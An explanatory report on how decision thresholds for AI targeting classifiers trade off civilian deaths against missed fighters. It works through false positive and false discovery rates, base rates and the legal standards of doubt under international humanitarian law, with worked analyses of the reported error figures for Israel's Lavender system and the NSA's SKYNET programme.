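# Setting decision thresholds for AI classifiers where false positives kill people

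## What a decision threshold does and who bears its errors

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or diseased and healthy tissue. Many classifiers first give each case a numerical score that should express how likely it is to belong to the class of interest. The system then flags each case that scores at or above a set value, called the decision threshold. Armed forces have begun to use classifiers to propose people and objects for attack. In these systems, a flag marks someone or something as a target, and a wrong flag can lead to a civilian's death.

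International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians and limits how the parties may attack. This report uses "military objective" broadly to mean any person or object that a party may lawfully attack. The verification duty, in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to take every feasible step to confirm that the target is a military objective. Under a related rule, they must treat doubtful cases as civilian.

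### From data to a score

Developers typically train a classifier on records of known targets and non-targets, and the program identifies the traits that are more common among the targets. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Wolf (2025) distinguishes traits that make a person a lawful target from traits that merely correlate with being one. His example of a legally determinative feature is transporting munitions for an armed group. A uniform is only a proxy feature, because soldiers are lawful targets by belonging to the enemy's forces, whatever they wear, but this proxy is rarely wrong where armies enforce the wearing of uniforms.

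Fighters who wear no uniform and live among civilians show no single reliable sign, so a classifier has to combine many weak ones. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90 per cent probability of being a target. With nine signs the probability is 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it is about 70. The classifier's score expresses this probability on a scale the developers choose. Scores from Lavender, an Israeli system whose use in Gaza is disputed, reportedly ran from 1 to 100.

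Wolf explains that flagging only people who show every trait limits false positives but can miss many targets. Suppose that 99 per cent of the people who fit the whole pattern are targets, but only half of all targets fit it. Almost every flag is then correct, but the system misses half of the targets. If the attacker accepts a 90 per cent fit instead, the system finds more of the targets but also flags more civilians.

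### The four outcomes

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. A system scores 1,000 people in a district, of whom 50 are fighters whom the attacker may lawfully target and 950 are civilians. It gives a score of 0.9 to 20 people, including 18 fighters; 0.5 to 40 people, including 20 fighters; 0.1 to 80 people, including 8 fighters; and close to zero to the remaining 860 people, including 4 fighters. Each row of the table below shows the result of one possible threshold.

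| Threshold | Targets flagged (true positives) | Civilians flagged (false positives) | Targets not flagged (false negatives) | Civilians not flagged (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 94 | 4 | 856 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 22 | 12 | 928 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 | 32 | 948 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 72 civilians off the list and lets 8 more fighters escape. Raising it to 0.9 takes off another 20 civilians and lets 20 more fighters escape. As the threshold rises, more fighters escape for each civilian taken off the list. The threshold divides the errors between the two sides, and no setting removes both kinds. Only better information, or a classifier that makes better use of it, can reduce both together.

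Two of the measures that summarise a row have similar names. The false positive rate is the share of all non-targets that the system flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 22 of 950 civilians, or 2.3 per cent. The false discovery rate is the share of all flags that are wrong, which at the same threshold is 22 of 60, or 37 per cent. Precision is one minus the false discovery rate, here 63 per cent. A civilian in the district who wonders how likely the system is to flag her needs the false positive rate, while a commander who wonders how likely a name on his list of 60 is to be wrong needs the false discovery rate.

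In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014), the pharmacologist David Colquhoun considered a screening test for mild cognitive impairment, which one person in a hundred has. The test detects 80 per cent of people with the condition and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those without it. Among 10,000 people, it therefore finds 80 of the 100 real cases but also flags 495 people without the condition, so 86 per cent of its positive results are wrong.

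The same confusion arises in writing on drug-safety software, and the review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* warns that the two terms are not interchangeable. Legal writing on targeting often uses one phrase, "rate of false positives", for both. Wolf first defines it as the rate at which non-targets are classified as targets, which is the false positive rate. His later example, two wrong classifications in every ten people classified as targets, is a false discovery rate. Statisticians' usage varies too. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) wrote that "false-positive rate" might have been the better name for what he had called the false discovery rate. Anyone who reads that a targeting system has a false positive rate of 1 per cent should therefore check whether that means 1 per cent of non-targets or 1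 per cent of the people classified as targets. In the invented district, the first would put nine or ten civilians on the list, and the second less than one.

### What a score promises

Precision is an average over everyone flagged, so it can hide large differences between individuals. The 60 people flagged at a threshold of 0.5 include 20 whose chance of being a fighter is nine in ten and 40 whose chance is even. Precision is 63 per cent, but nobody on the list has a 63 per cent chance of being a fighter. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues from the treaty's wording and drafting history that the verification duty applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a category. In his example, mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but this does not establish whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.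 By the same reasoning, a high average across the list does not verify the person on it who is least likely to be a fighter, and the threshold determines how low that person's probability may be.

All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that of all cases scored 0.9, nine in ten really are targets. The scores in the invented district are calibrated by construction, but real scores may not be. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that a model can rank cases well and still assign them the wrong probabilities.

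Suppose the system had given the group of 40 a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The order of the 1,000 people would be the same, so every measure that depends only on the order would be the same too. But a commander who had decided to accept nothing below 0.8 would receive these 40 names, half of them civilians, and would believe that at least four in five were fighters. A threshold stated as a probability can be taken literally only if somebody has checked the system's calibration under conditions like those of actual use, because a change of place or of enemy behaviour (a distribution shift) can make the probabilities wrong.

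### Between a flag and an attack

The consequence of a flag depends on the kind of system. A decision support system proposes targets or actions to a human, who decides. An autonomous weapon system, under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. There is no agreed international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but Sari cites similar wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross and from the chair of the United Nations expert group on the subject. The Phalanx naval gun, in service since 1980, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without an operator's input. Such systems have so far operated mostly where there are few civilians.

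In a decision support system, at least one layer of human decision lies between the software's output and the use of force, so a person may still reject a false positive. In an autonomous weapon system, no person reviews the flag, and the threshold may be the last check before the system attacks a wrongly flagged civilian. The distinction is not entirely firm. Sari takes seriously the objection that one person who rubber-stamps every proposal could be enough to keep a system out of the autonomous category. The American definition of an autonomous weapon system may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it changes that definition.

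Classification is one of several stages leading to an attack, and according to Wolf each stage can add its own errors. The first is legal qualification, in which the attacker decides which people or objects count as military objectives, for instance all active members of a certain armed group. The attacker then chooses a method of classification, which may be soldiers who meet each person face to face, analysts with files, or software whose proposals a human confirms. Next, the attacker chooses the features to use and, in Wolf's account, the threshold, which is the probability that counts as sufficient. The software then applies these choices to actual people, and a human accepts or rejects the result. Finally, the attacker has to identify and locate the person flagged, because a system that works from data may flag someone whose whereabouts nobody knows.

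Even a perfect threshold would leave much unprotected. If the attacker has wrongly qualified a class of civilians as targets, a more accurate classifier will only find more of them. Identification can fail too, as it did during the Kosovo war, when the attackers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because they mistook it for a different building. Software that identifies people, by their faces for example, needs its own threshold for how close a match must be, with the same trade-off between the two errors. Errors from the two stages also accumulate. If nine in ten flags were right, and nine in ten identifications were right independently of the flags, only 81 in 100 attacks would reach a person who was both correctly flagged and correctly identified. Wolf concludes that the verification duty has to cover every stage, since careless identification could otherwise undo the most careful qualification.

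### Who pays for which error

People who know classifiers from medicine tend to consider a missed case the worse error. For a serious but treatable infection, *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* describes clinicians who "err on the side of caution", which here means using a low threshold. They accept more false positives because overtreatment, even with side effects, is better than leaving the disease untreated.

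In medicine, a false positive usually does limited and often reversible harm, and both kinds of error fall on the patient, whom the test is meant to help. The reasoning depends on these two facts, and neither holds in targeting. A false positive there can kill the person flagged, who gains nothing from the procedure. A false negative first harms the attacker, who loses an opportunity to strike, and the missed fighter may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. But the attacker can often look again for a missed target and can never undo a strike on the wrong person. Civilians therefore bear most of the harm from a threshold set too low, though they have no say in setting it, while the side that sets it bears much of the harm from one set too high.

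Whether a high threshold is the humane one depends on what the system is looking for. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, propose software that detects protected things, such as a red cross on a tent or a person surrendering, and blocks the attack. They tabulate every combination of what is there, what the operator perceives and what the machine detects. Protection fails in only one of the eight combinations, where the object is protected and both the operator and the machine miss it. A false positive of this software means an attack wrongly called off, while a false negative can kill, so the low threshold that doctors habitually set is right for this detector.

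The sources differ on who should set the threshold and how. The medical guidance on performance evaluation says that a threshold should be linked to the consequences of misclassification, but does not specify whose consequences count. Wolf gives the task to a commander, who must quantify and weigh both kinds of error. Devitt and colleagues, writing about a network for sharing information on protected sites, expect each state to set its thresholds for action according to its risk appetite and political will. That prediction is probably fair, but a state's risk appetite is a weak justification for a threshold when other people bear the risk.

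Checking the number afterwards is even harder. The table above includes error counts only because the example specified who the 50 fighters were, and an attacker who had such a list would not need a classifier. The problem is therefore who sets the threshold, on what grounds, and how anyone could tell that it is wrong.

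## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

Under the doubt rule in Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. If any doubt protected a person, an attacker could not lawfully strike anyone with a score below 1, and a classifier that works from probabilities cannot justify a score of 1. The rule would protect hardly anyone if only overwhelming doubt counted.

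### What the drafters left open

The rule comes from the diplomatic conference that drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, trace the debate through the conference records. Some delegates wanted a sharper presumption that soldiers would understand more easily. Australia proposed presuming that a doubtful person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the presumption last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act. Either text would have specified what ends the doubt. The conference adopted neither. It changed only the verb, choosing between "presumed" and "considered" to avoid a clash with the rule on prisoners of war. For objects, the delegates argued over an exception for zones where troops were in contact with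 the enemy. Its supporters thought soldiers would not respect a presumption that put them at risk, but Article 52(3) contains no such exception.

Later commentary has at least established a minimum level of certainty. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, three lawyers who took part in the conference, read the rule as forbidding attacks based on "mere speculation", and Schmitt and Schauss find no opposition to that reading. The 1987 commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted by Voss (2025) in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, adds that planners with even slight doubt must call for more information. Slight doubt therefore obliges an attacker to look again, as far as feasible, and greater doubt obliges him to hold his fire. Only the duty to hold fire needs a limit on how much doubt the law tolerates, and the drafters did not set one.

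### The standards in use

States have since adopted widely varying wording. *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, an essay by the legal scholar Adil Haque for Just Security, reports that the Netherlands gives a person the benefit of "any uncertainty" about civilian status, and that Spain and the Special Court for Sierra Leone take a similar position. France and the United Kingdom apply the rule only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. They add that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. As Schmitt and Schauss note, this addition makes the amount of tolerable doubt depend partly on military factors.

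The best-known judicial test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Schmitt, Articles of War, 2023) quotes the trial chamber's 2003 judgment, which forbids attacking a person when it is not reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. A sincere belief is not enough if it is unreasonable. The chamber did not say how probable it must be that the person is a combatant for the belief to be reasonable.

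American rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq required "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. Israel used the same phrase to describe its practice in Gaza in 2014. The US Army lawyer John Merriam objected to the phrase because it sounds like a fixed quantity. In his view, reasonableness may come close to certainty at a high headquarters with ample intelligence and time, while a small unit under pressure needs much less. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, which quotes him, argues that the phrase could mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to something like proof beyond reasonable doubt.

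"Near certainty" comes from the 2013 US policy on strikes against terrorist suspects outside active war zones. According to Schmitt and Schauss, it applied both to the target and to the absence of harm to non-combatants. The term can mislead anyone choosing a threshold, because an attacker has to be sure of three things: that a person is a lawful target, that he is at the place of attack, and that nobody else there will be hurt. According to the Just Security essay, the 2013 policy set a standard for the person's presence but left the earlier decision, whether he was a lawful target, to subordinate rules. A targeting classifier usually helps with that earlier decision. A system could locate the right man with near certainty even if the evidence that he is a fighter is poor.

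Some American rules for drone strikes did not use probabilities. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the person belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and there could be no contradictory intelligence. A rule of this kind tests what the evidence consists of, which a single score does not show.

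### American law and policy from 2023 to 2026

The United States is not among the 174 parties to the Protocol, so its view of the doubt rule appears mainly in the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's guidance for its own forces. In the 2015 edition, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. It reversed that position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from an error, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

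Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reported the revision, which added a subsection on precautions to verify targets. Haque had earlier criticised the Pentagon for leaving the verification duty out of the 1,236-page manual. Schmitt welcomed the revision but acknowledged some colleagues' worry that talk of a presumption might make soldiers hesitate. In the same Articles of War series, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts called the presumption a misnomer. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, judged the change in legal interpretation significant but its implementation confusing. That criticism applies with some force to software. The revision makes civilian status the default for an unknown person but does not settle how much evidence displaces that default, since scores of 0.6 and 0.95 both "indicate"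 something.

No later revision of this passage appears to have been published, but policy changed quickly. President Biden's memorandum of October 2022 required presidential approval for strikes outside conventional war zones and, as Kokotakis (2023) reported, near certainty that they would harm no civilians. According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the rules of his first term. The published text of those rules, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), keeps the requirement of near certainty that non-combatants will not be hurt, but the words on how sure the attacker must be that the target is present are blacked out. Human Rights Watch (2017) cited reports that this standard had dropped from near certainty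 to reasonable certainty.

The rules also permit variations. Officials who reviewed them in 2021 found that the versions for certain countries often kept the near-certainty standard for women and children but accepted reasonable certainty for civilian men (Salon 2021, citing the *New York Times*). In a classifier, this would mean a lower threshold for half the adult population, with sex as the proxy feature.

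In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a further directive that widened the range of people commanders could target and reduced central control. A senior defence official told CBS News that the lower threshold for a strike raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also ended its programme for reducing civilian harm that year. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August, in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, that the programme may be partly restored. Yet for 2025 the White House recorded "no change" in its criteria for designating a person as lawfully targetable under the main counterterrorism statute. By the government's account, then, the change was to the margin that policy adds above the legal minimum.

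### Rival readings of the minimum

Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, deny that the minimum is a fixed point. In their view, an attacker may tolerate more doubt as the value of the target grows. They express this as an inequality, in which an attack is lawful if

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

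The probability of achieving the effect is the chance that the identification is correct, multiplied by the chance that the strike kills the target and by the strength of the link between that death and the effect the attacker wants. Killing an insurgent leader whom the group can replace within days may achieve little, even if his identity is certain. The probability of harm is the chance that the identification is mistaken, multiplied by the chance that the strike kills. This calculation excludes harm to bystanders, which is covered by the separate rule of proportionality. That rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

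Their main argument is an analogy with the proportionality rule, which already lets a large military advantage justify more civilian harm. They also cite the ICRC's guidance, which ties the required certainty to the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that an error would do to the attacker's forces or to civilians. The guidance supports a variable standard. The analogy is weaker, because the proportionality rule governs harm to people near a target whose military status the attacker has already established. In a doubtful case, the attacker has not established that the target is lawful, and the law forbids direct attacks on civilians whatever their deaths might achieve.

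Geoffrey Corn, another American law professor, prefers fixed standards arranged in tiers. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his 2012 proposal, which borrows from US constitutional law on searches, where the police need stronger grounds for a more intrusive search. Corn would accept the equivalent of reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and military equipment. He would require probable cause for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets outside an area of active fighting. Corn argues that definite standards are easier to apply than a general requirement to be reasonable. Schmitt and Schauss reply that tiers fit states' contextual approach less well than direct weighing does.

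Under Haque's standard, an attacker must at least reasonably believe, on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence, that the target is military. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises with the harm that a mistake would do to civilians, and it rises steeply as the military value of the suspected target declines. The increase is steep because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

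Schmitt and Schauss discuss an example from Haque's work involving three armed men. If the men threaten nobody at present, a soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before he attacks. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, he need only be "reasonably confident" of it, and if they seem about to attack many more, "reasonable belief" is enough. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law. But the doubt rule already treats the two errors unequally, since it presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

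### A commander and a clerk at 70 per cent

Suppose a calibrated classifier assesses two people in civilian clothes in an active war zone. It identifies one as a senior commander of an armed group and the other as the group's payroll clerk, each with a score of 0.7. If it is wrong about either person, that person is an ordinary civilian. Nobody else is nearby, and the attacker has no feasible way to learn more before the chance to strike passes.

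No threshold can settle whether the payroll clerk is a lawful target, because the dispute is over which members may be attacked. The ICRC holds that only members with a continuous combat function lose their protection, so the clerk remains a civilian for targeting purposes even if his membership is certain. Schmitt, Schauss and the Pentagon consider every member a lawful target except medical and religious staff. The comparison below adopts their view, since under the ICRC's view there would be no threshold to set for the clerk.

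| Reading | Suspected commander | Suspected clerk | Number it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubt (Netherlands, Spain) | No attack | No attack | 1, which no classifier can honestly reach |
| Schmitt and Schauss | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful | None until someone values both outcomes |
| Corn | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Just over 0.5, for one tier |
| Haque | Lawful if the evidence is reliable | Unlawful | A floor somewhere above 0.5 |

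The result of Schmitt and Schauss's inequality depends on values that somebody has to invent. Suppose the harm of killing a civilian by mistake counts as 1, the effect of removing the commander as 2.5, and the effect of removing the clerk as 0.2. At a score of 0.7, the expected benefit of striking the commander is 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75, which exceeds the expected civilian harm of 0.3 × 1. For the clerk, the benefit is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, which is less than 0.3. The chance that the strike kills is the same on both sides, so it drops out. With these values, the clerk would need a score above 0.83, while the commander would remain a lawful target at any score above about 0.29. An attacker could then kill a man who was more than twice as likely to be a civilian as a commander. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the inequality mechanically and hold that nobody can express such values mathematically.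 Still, apart from the ban on speculation, nothing in the inequality prevents this outcome.

Schmitt had earlier supported a stricter rule. In 2016 he, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman proposed that the Pentagon recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever most of the evidence points that way or the commanding officer lacks fair confidence that the target is military. A score of 0.29 would trigger the presumption on both grounds. The later inequality is easier to reconcile with the law if it applies only above such a minimum level of confidence, which would bring it close to Haque's position.

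Corn's tiers depend on the type of target and the setting, so the same standard applies to both suspects. Members of an armed group in civilian clothes do not clearly belong to any of his categories, but within a war zone the strictest standard that might apply is preponderance of the evidence, and 0.7 exceeds it. Far from the fighting, the standard would be clear and convincing proof, which has no agreed percentage but probably requires more than 0.7.

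Under Haque's approach, a reasonable belief may justify attacking the leader when waiting is not feasible, whereas attacking a purely administrative member might require near certainty. His minimum standard also requires evidence reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all, rather than suspending judgement, and a score cannot express that reliability. A score of 0.7 may rest on months of consistent observation or on two weak signs that happened to occur together in the training data. Both scores can be calibrated, but only the first might meet Haque's standard.

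### A strike that fails every reading

In the case Haque examines most closely, the quality of the evidence mattered more than the choice between readings of the law. On 21 September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed two homes of the Razzo family in Mosul and killed four people. Intelligence reports had suggested that the Islamic State group used a building next to the homes. Drones filmed the site for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which analysts interpreted as "access control". The analysts saw no weapons but reasoned that the group would have hidden them.

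Haque objects that men opening a gate are as consistent with a family home as with a headquarters, so the footage brought the attackers no closer to verifying the target. A sign that is equally common among targets and civilians should not change the probability. The attackers handled the missing weapons even worse, since they would have counted weapons as evidence of a target but did not count their absence against it. Haque finds that, on the disclosed facts, the strike fails every plausible reading of the doubt rule, from "any doubt" to "substantial doubt", as well as his own minimum standard. He adds that parts of the coalition's report are secret and that he cannot be certain the strike was unlawful. If he is right, a stricter threshold would not have saved the family unless the analysts had also stopped counting neutral signs as evidence.

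### Why no percentage exists, and what an engineer can enter

The drafters had proposals for a more definite test but chose vague wording, which allowed states with different practices to accept the same text. Courts have had little need for a figure, because they judge particular attacks after the event and can ask whether a belief was reasonable in the circumstances. The ICRC's guidance expressly sets aside the criminal-trial standard and requires the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve, which differs between a patrol under fire and a planning cell with a week to decide. A single percentage would be too strict for the patrol or too lax for the planning cell. Until recently, a percentage would also have had little to apply to, since neither a sniper nor an analyst reports a belief as 0.7. Governments probably also prefer the freedom that a vague standard gives them. When the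 Pentagon's general counsel announced the 2023 revision, she stressed that the law does not prevent timely decisions in high-intensity conflicts.

Software that flags people by score has to use some threshold, even if it is a default that nobody has examined. The law doesn't set a number, but it does rule some out. For a system that proposes people for attack, a threshold of 0.5 or less is very hard to defend, because it admits people who are at least as likely to be civilians as targets. That is contrary to Haque's floor, to Corn's standard for civilians who join the fighting and to Schmitt's own 2016 proposal. The 40 people with a score of 0.5 in the invented district would all fail these standards. A lower threshold may be acceptable if a flag leads only to further surveillance, because the 1987 commentary calls for more information whenever there is doubt.

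The attack determines how far above one half the threshold should be, but a system applies the same threshold to many attacks. Whoever sets it in advance usually does not know whether troops will be in danger or a target will be about to escape. Most readings accept these circumstances as reasons to tolerate more doubt, so a general threshold should not assume them. It should be near the deliberate end of Merriam's scale, where reasonableness may approach certainty. A single threshold for a mixed list must likewise be high enough for the least important person on it. Under Haque's reading, that person is the clerk, and the standard is close to certainty.

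Separate thresholds for commanders and clerks would follow the sliding scale more closely, but the system or its users may infer a person's importance from the same data as his membership. A civilian wrongly identified as a commander would then lose protection both through the mistaken score and through the lower threshold for commanders.

An engineer has no authority to make these legal and military judgements alone. The commander who approves the threshold, with legal advice, should record which reading of the doubt rule it follows and how far policy raises it above the legal minimum. If a later government withdraws the policy, as the US government did in 2025, the software's maintainers can then see how far they can lower the threshold without breaking the law.

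## Estimating how rare targets are and how many flags are wrong

To judge whether nine in ten names on his list are right, a commander needs to know both the classifier's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everyone the system scores. When targets are rare, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones, as they did in Colquhoun's screening example.

### Bayes' rule for flags

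Let N be the number of people scored, b the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of targets that the system flags) and f the false positive rate. The group contains bN targets, and the system flags dbN of them. It also contains (1 − b)N non-targets, and the system flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

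This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a system scores 2.3 million people, of whom 30,000 are lawful targets, a base rate of 1.3 per cent. If it detects 90 per cent of the targets, it makes 27,000 correct flags. The number of wrong flags depends on what share of the other 2,270,000 people it flags.

| False positive rate | Civilians flagged | All flags | Precision |
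|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,700 | 49,700 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 2,270 | 29,270 | 92% |
| 0.012% | about 270 | about 27,270 | 99% |

The last row is calculated backwards from a list that is 99 per cent correct. With 27,000 correct flags, such a list can contain at most 27,000 / 99 wrong ones, or about 273. Dividing that by 2,270,000 civilians gives a false positive rate of 0.012 per cent, or about one civilian in 8,300.

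Lowering the false positive rate raises precision much more than improving detection does. Cutting the rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises precision from 54 to 92 per cent. If the rate stayed at 1 per cent, a system that found all 30,000 targets would still have a precision of only 57 per cent.

The same software looks far better in a test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians. If it detects 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians, its precision in that test is 99 per cent. A supplier could honestly report that figure to a buyer, even though almost half the flags in the territory would be wrong.

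Scores have the same problem if a classifier learns from equal numbers of targets and civilians and nobody corrects for the real base rate. In that training set, a score of 0.9 means the odds that someone is a target are 9 to 1. In the territory, where there are about 76 civilians for each target, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 76, or a probability of about 11 per cent.

That calculation uses Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds that a flagged person is a target equal the odds before the flag multiplied by d/f, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a target than a civilian. In the example the odds start at 1 to 76, so reaching 99 to 1 takes a ratio of about 7,500. Single signs are much weaker. Changing mobile phones every few months is one sign proposed for such systems. If it were three times as common among militants as among civilians, reaching the required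 ratio would take nine independent signs of that strength. People who flee their homes change both phones and addresses, so a system that counts these as two independent signs will overstate the odds that they are targets.

### Lavender's 10 per cent

The Israeli army's Lavender system reportedly rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents by their resemblance to known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers put its errors at about 10 per cent.

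The 10 per cent has to be a false discovery rate. If it were a false positive rate, Lavender would have wrongly flagged 10 per cent of more than two million civilians, or over 200,000 people, several times the number on the whole list. As a share of the list, it means about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged and 33,300 correctly flagged. Among some 2.26 million non-targets, 3,700 errors are a false positive rate of about 0.16 per cent, which most engineers would be pleased with in another application. To reach 99 per cent precision with the same 33,300 correct flags, the system could have made only about 340 errors.

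If 10 per cent of the 37,000 flags were wrong, the other 33,300 were correct, so Gaza must have had at least 33,300 militants. If only 30,000 people there met the legal test, at least 7,000 of the flags were wrong, or 19 per cent, even if the system had missed nobody. The reported 10 per cent error rate therefore depends on who counted as a militant.

Abraham's sources said the army got this figure about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of its lists. Randomly sampling flags is a sound way to estimate precision because it doesn't require knowing the base rate, but it gives no information about the militants the system missed. The sample was also small. If the staff checked 300 people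 and found 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000.

The checkers' criterion for a correct flag matters more than the sampling error. Affiliation with Hamas is a wider category than membership of its armed wing, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. took the same check to mean that 10 per cent of the people on the list were not in the armed wing. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, the share who were not lawful targets was above 10 per cent. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe the rating as the probability of membership in a militant group or closeness to one, and closeness does not make someone a lawful target.

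The check may also have missed a common kind of error. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone unrelated, who then died in his place. A checker who confirmed that the registered owner was a militant would have marked this kind of case as correct.

Both the threshold and the definition of a Hamas operative changed over time. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit described a similar system and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." B. said that superiors pressed for more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and the total changed with the definition. Multiplying it by an error rate from one early sample therefore combines figures from two different times.

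The people added by a lower threshold are also less likely to be militants than those already listed. Suppose the threshold used for the sample produced 20,000 names, 10 per cent of them wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names, 30 per cent of them wrong. The full list would then contain 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent, but officers would still be quoting the sample's 10 per cent.

Israel disputes much of this account. In 2024 the military denied to +972 that such a kill list existed. It said its AI tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify every target. Abraham's sources said that for junior suspects this verification was only a brief check that the person was male. Abraham and Rachel Szor raised the allegations again in September 2026 in their film *NAZA*. The Israeli military (IDF) replied that only humans select and approve strikes, and that nobody could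 verify who the film's anonymous witnesses were. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports a longer rebuttal, in which the military described Lavender as a database that assists intelligence analysts, not one of approved targets, and said the interviewees mostly knew only the early stages of planning a strike.

These denials mainly concern what happens after a flag. None of the seven points in the October rebuttal includes an error rate or a number of people flagged, so there is no official figure to compare with the 10 per cent. The film adds little independent support for the article, since Abraham worked on both. Other newspapers have reported separately. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, raised questions about the accuracy of the military's systems, drawing on documents and on more than a dozen people familiar with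 those systems. Israel Hayom (2024) summarises a New York Times report that the army turned to a new AI system after using up its list of vetted targets. An army that strikes its well-documented targets first has to find the next ones in a pool where targets are rarer, so the base rate is lower.

Wolf uses Lavender as an illustration without assuming that the army used it as reported. Likewise, the arithmetic above shows only what the reported figures would imply if they were true.

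### SKYNET and the couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Leaked slides published by The Intercept in 2015 describe a classifier that used travel and calling patterns from about 55 million phones. The NSA had only seven known couriers to train the classifier on, and it set the threshold so that the system missed half of them. At that threshold, the slides report a false positive rate of 0.18 per cent for one version and 0.008 per cent for an improved one.

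Applied to 55 million phones, these rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 wrong flags. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the improved version would find 500 of them among 4,900 flags, a precision of about 10 per cent. If there were 100, its precision would be about 1 per cent. In both cases, most of the people flagged would not be couriers, even with a false positive rate below one in ten thousand.

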